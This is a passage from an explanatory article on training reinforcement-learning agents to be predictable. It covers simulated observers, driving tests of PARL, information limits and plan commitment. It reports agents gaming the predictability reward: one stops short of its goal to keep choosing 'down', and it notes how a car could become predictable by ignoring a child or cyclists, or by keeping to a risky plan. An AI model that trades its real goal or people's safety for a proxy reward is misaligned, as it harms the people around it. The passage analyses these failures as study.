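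Without the penalty for moving, the agent never reached its goal. It went to a place where the observer kept predicting "down" and stayed there choosing "down". Every forecast of its actions was correct, although the observer was wrong about where the agent was. When Lepers and colleagues rewarded predictable positions instead of predictable actions, the agent sometimes took a step backward, because the observer's forecast allowed for the possibility that the agent had turned back by mistake.

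Both results depend on a simulated observer whose reasoning the agent knows exactly. A person may expect different behaviour, so an agent that is predictable to the simulated observer may not be predictable to a person. The observer also predicts only one step at a time, so the reward doesn't directly favour an agent whose next five actions are easy to forecast together.

### When predictability conflicts with safety

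Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested PARL in two driving simulations, and the agents drove more cautiously in only one. On a highway, they slowed down and stopped overtaking. With $k=1$, they earned about 9% less reward per step than PPO agents, because the reward favours speed, but their episodes lasted longer, so their total reward was higher. In a roundabout, the agents kept up a constant high speed, which shortened their time in the least predictable part of the drive.

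An agent may also become more predictable by reacting less to surprises. For example, a self-driving car is easier to forecast if it never brakes for a child in the road. How strongly training favors this depends on the method.

PARL penalises randomness in the next state. The child's movements are random whether or not the car brakes, so PARL doesn't penalise braking itself. The penalty does encourage the car to avoid streets with children, or to leave them quickly.

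An information limit penalizes reacting to a child, because the car has to use information to notice the child. If a child appears in 1 of every 1,000 steps, watching for children uses about 0.011 bits per step, or 11.4 bits per child. At one in a million steps, it uses 21.4 bits per child. Watching is worthwhile if failing to react does more harm than the penalty for those bits. The required harm less than doubles when the event becomes a thousand times rarer, so avoiding a serious accident should easily justify the penalty. This assumes that the reward counts the full harm and that the agent met enough such events in training to learn from them. If the reward doesn't count frightening cyclists as harm, the penalty gives the agent a reason to ignore them.

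Committing to a plan delays the car's reactions when the expected loss from keeping to it is below the tolerance. Suppose a crash costs 100 points and the car tolerates a loss of 2 points. If keeping to the plan adds a 1% chance of a crash, the expected loss is 1 point, so the car keeps going. It can accept the same risk again at the next step. Because its $Q$ values are only estimates, it may also underestimate the danger and continue when it should brake. Developers could let the car break any plan to avoid a collision, whatever the tolerance. Other drivers could then rely on its announced turns in ordinary traffic, but they would have to see the child too to forecast the car's sudden stops.
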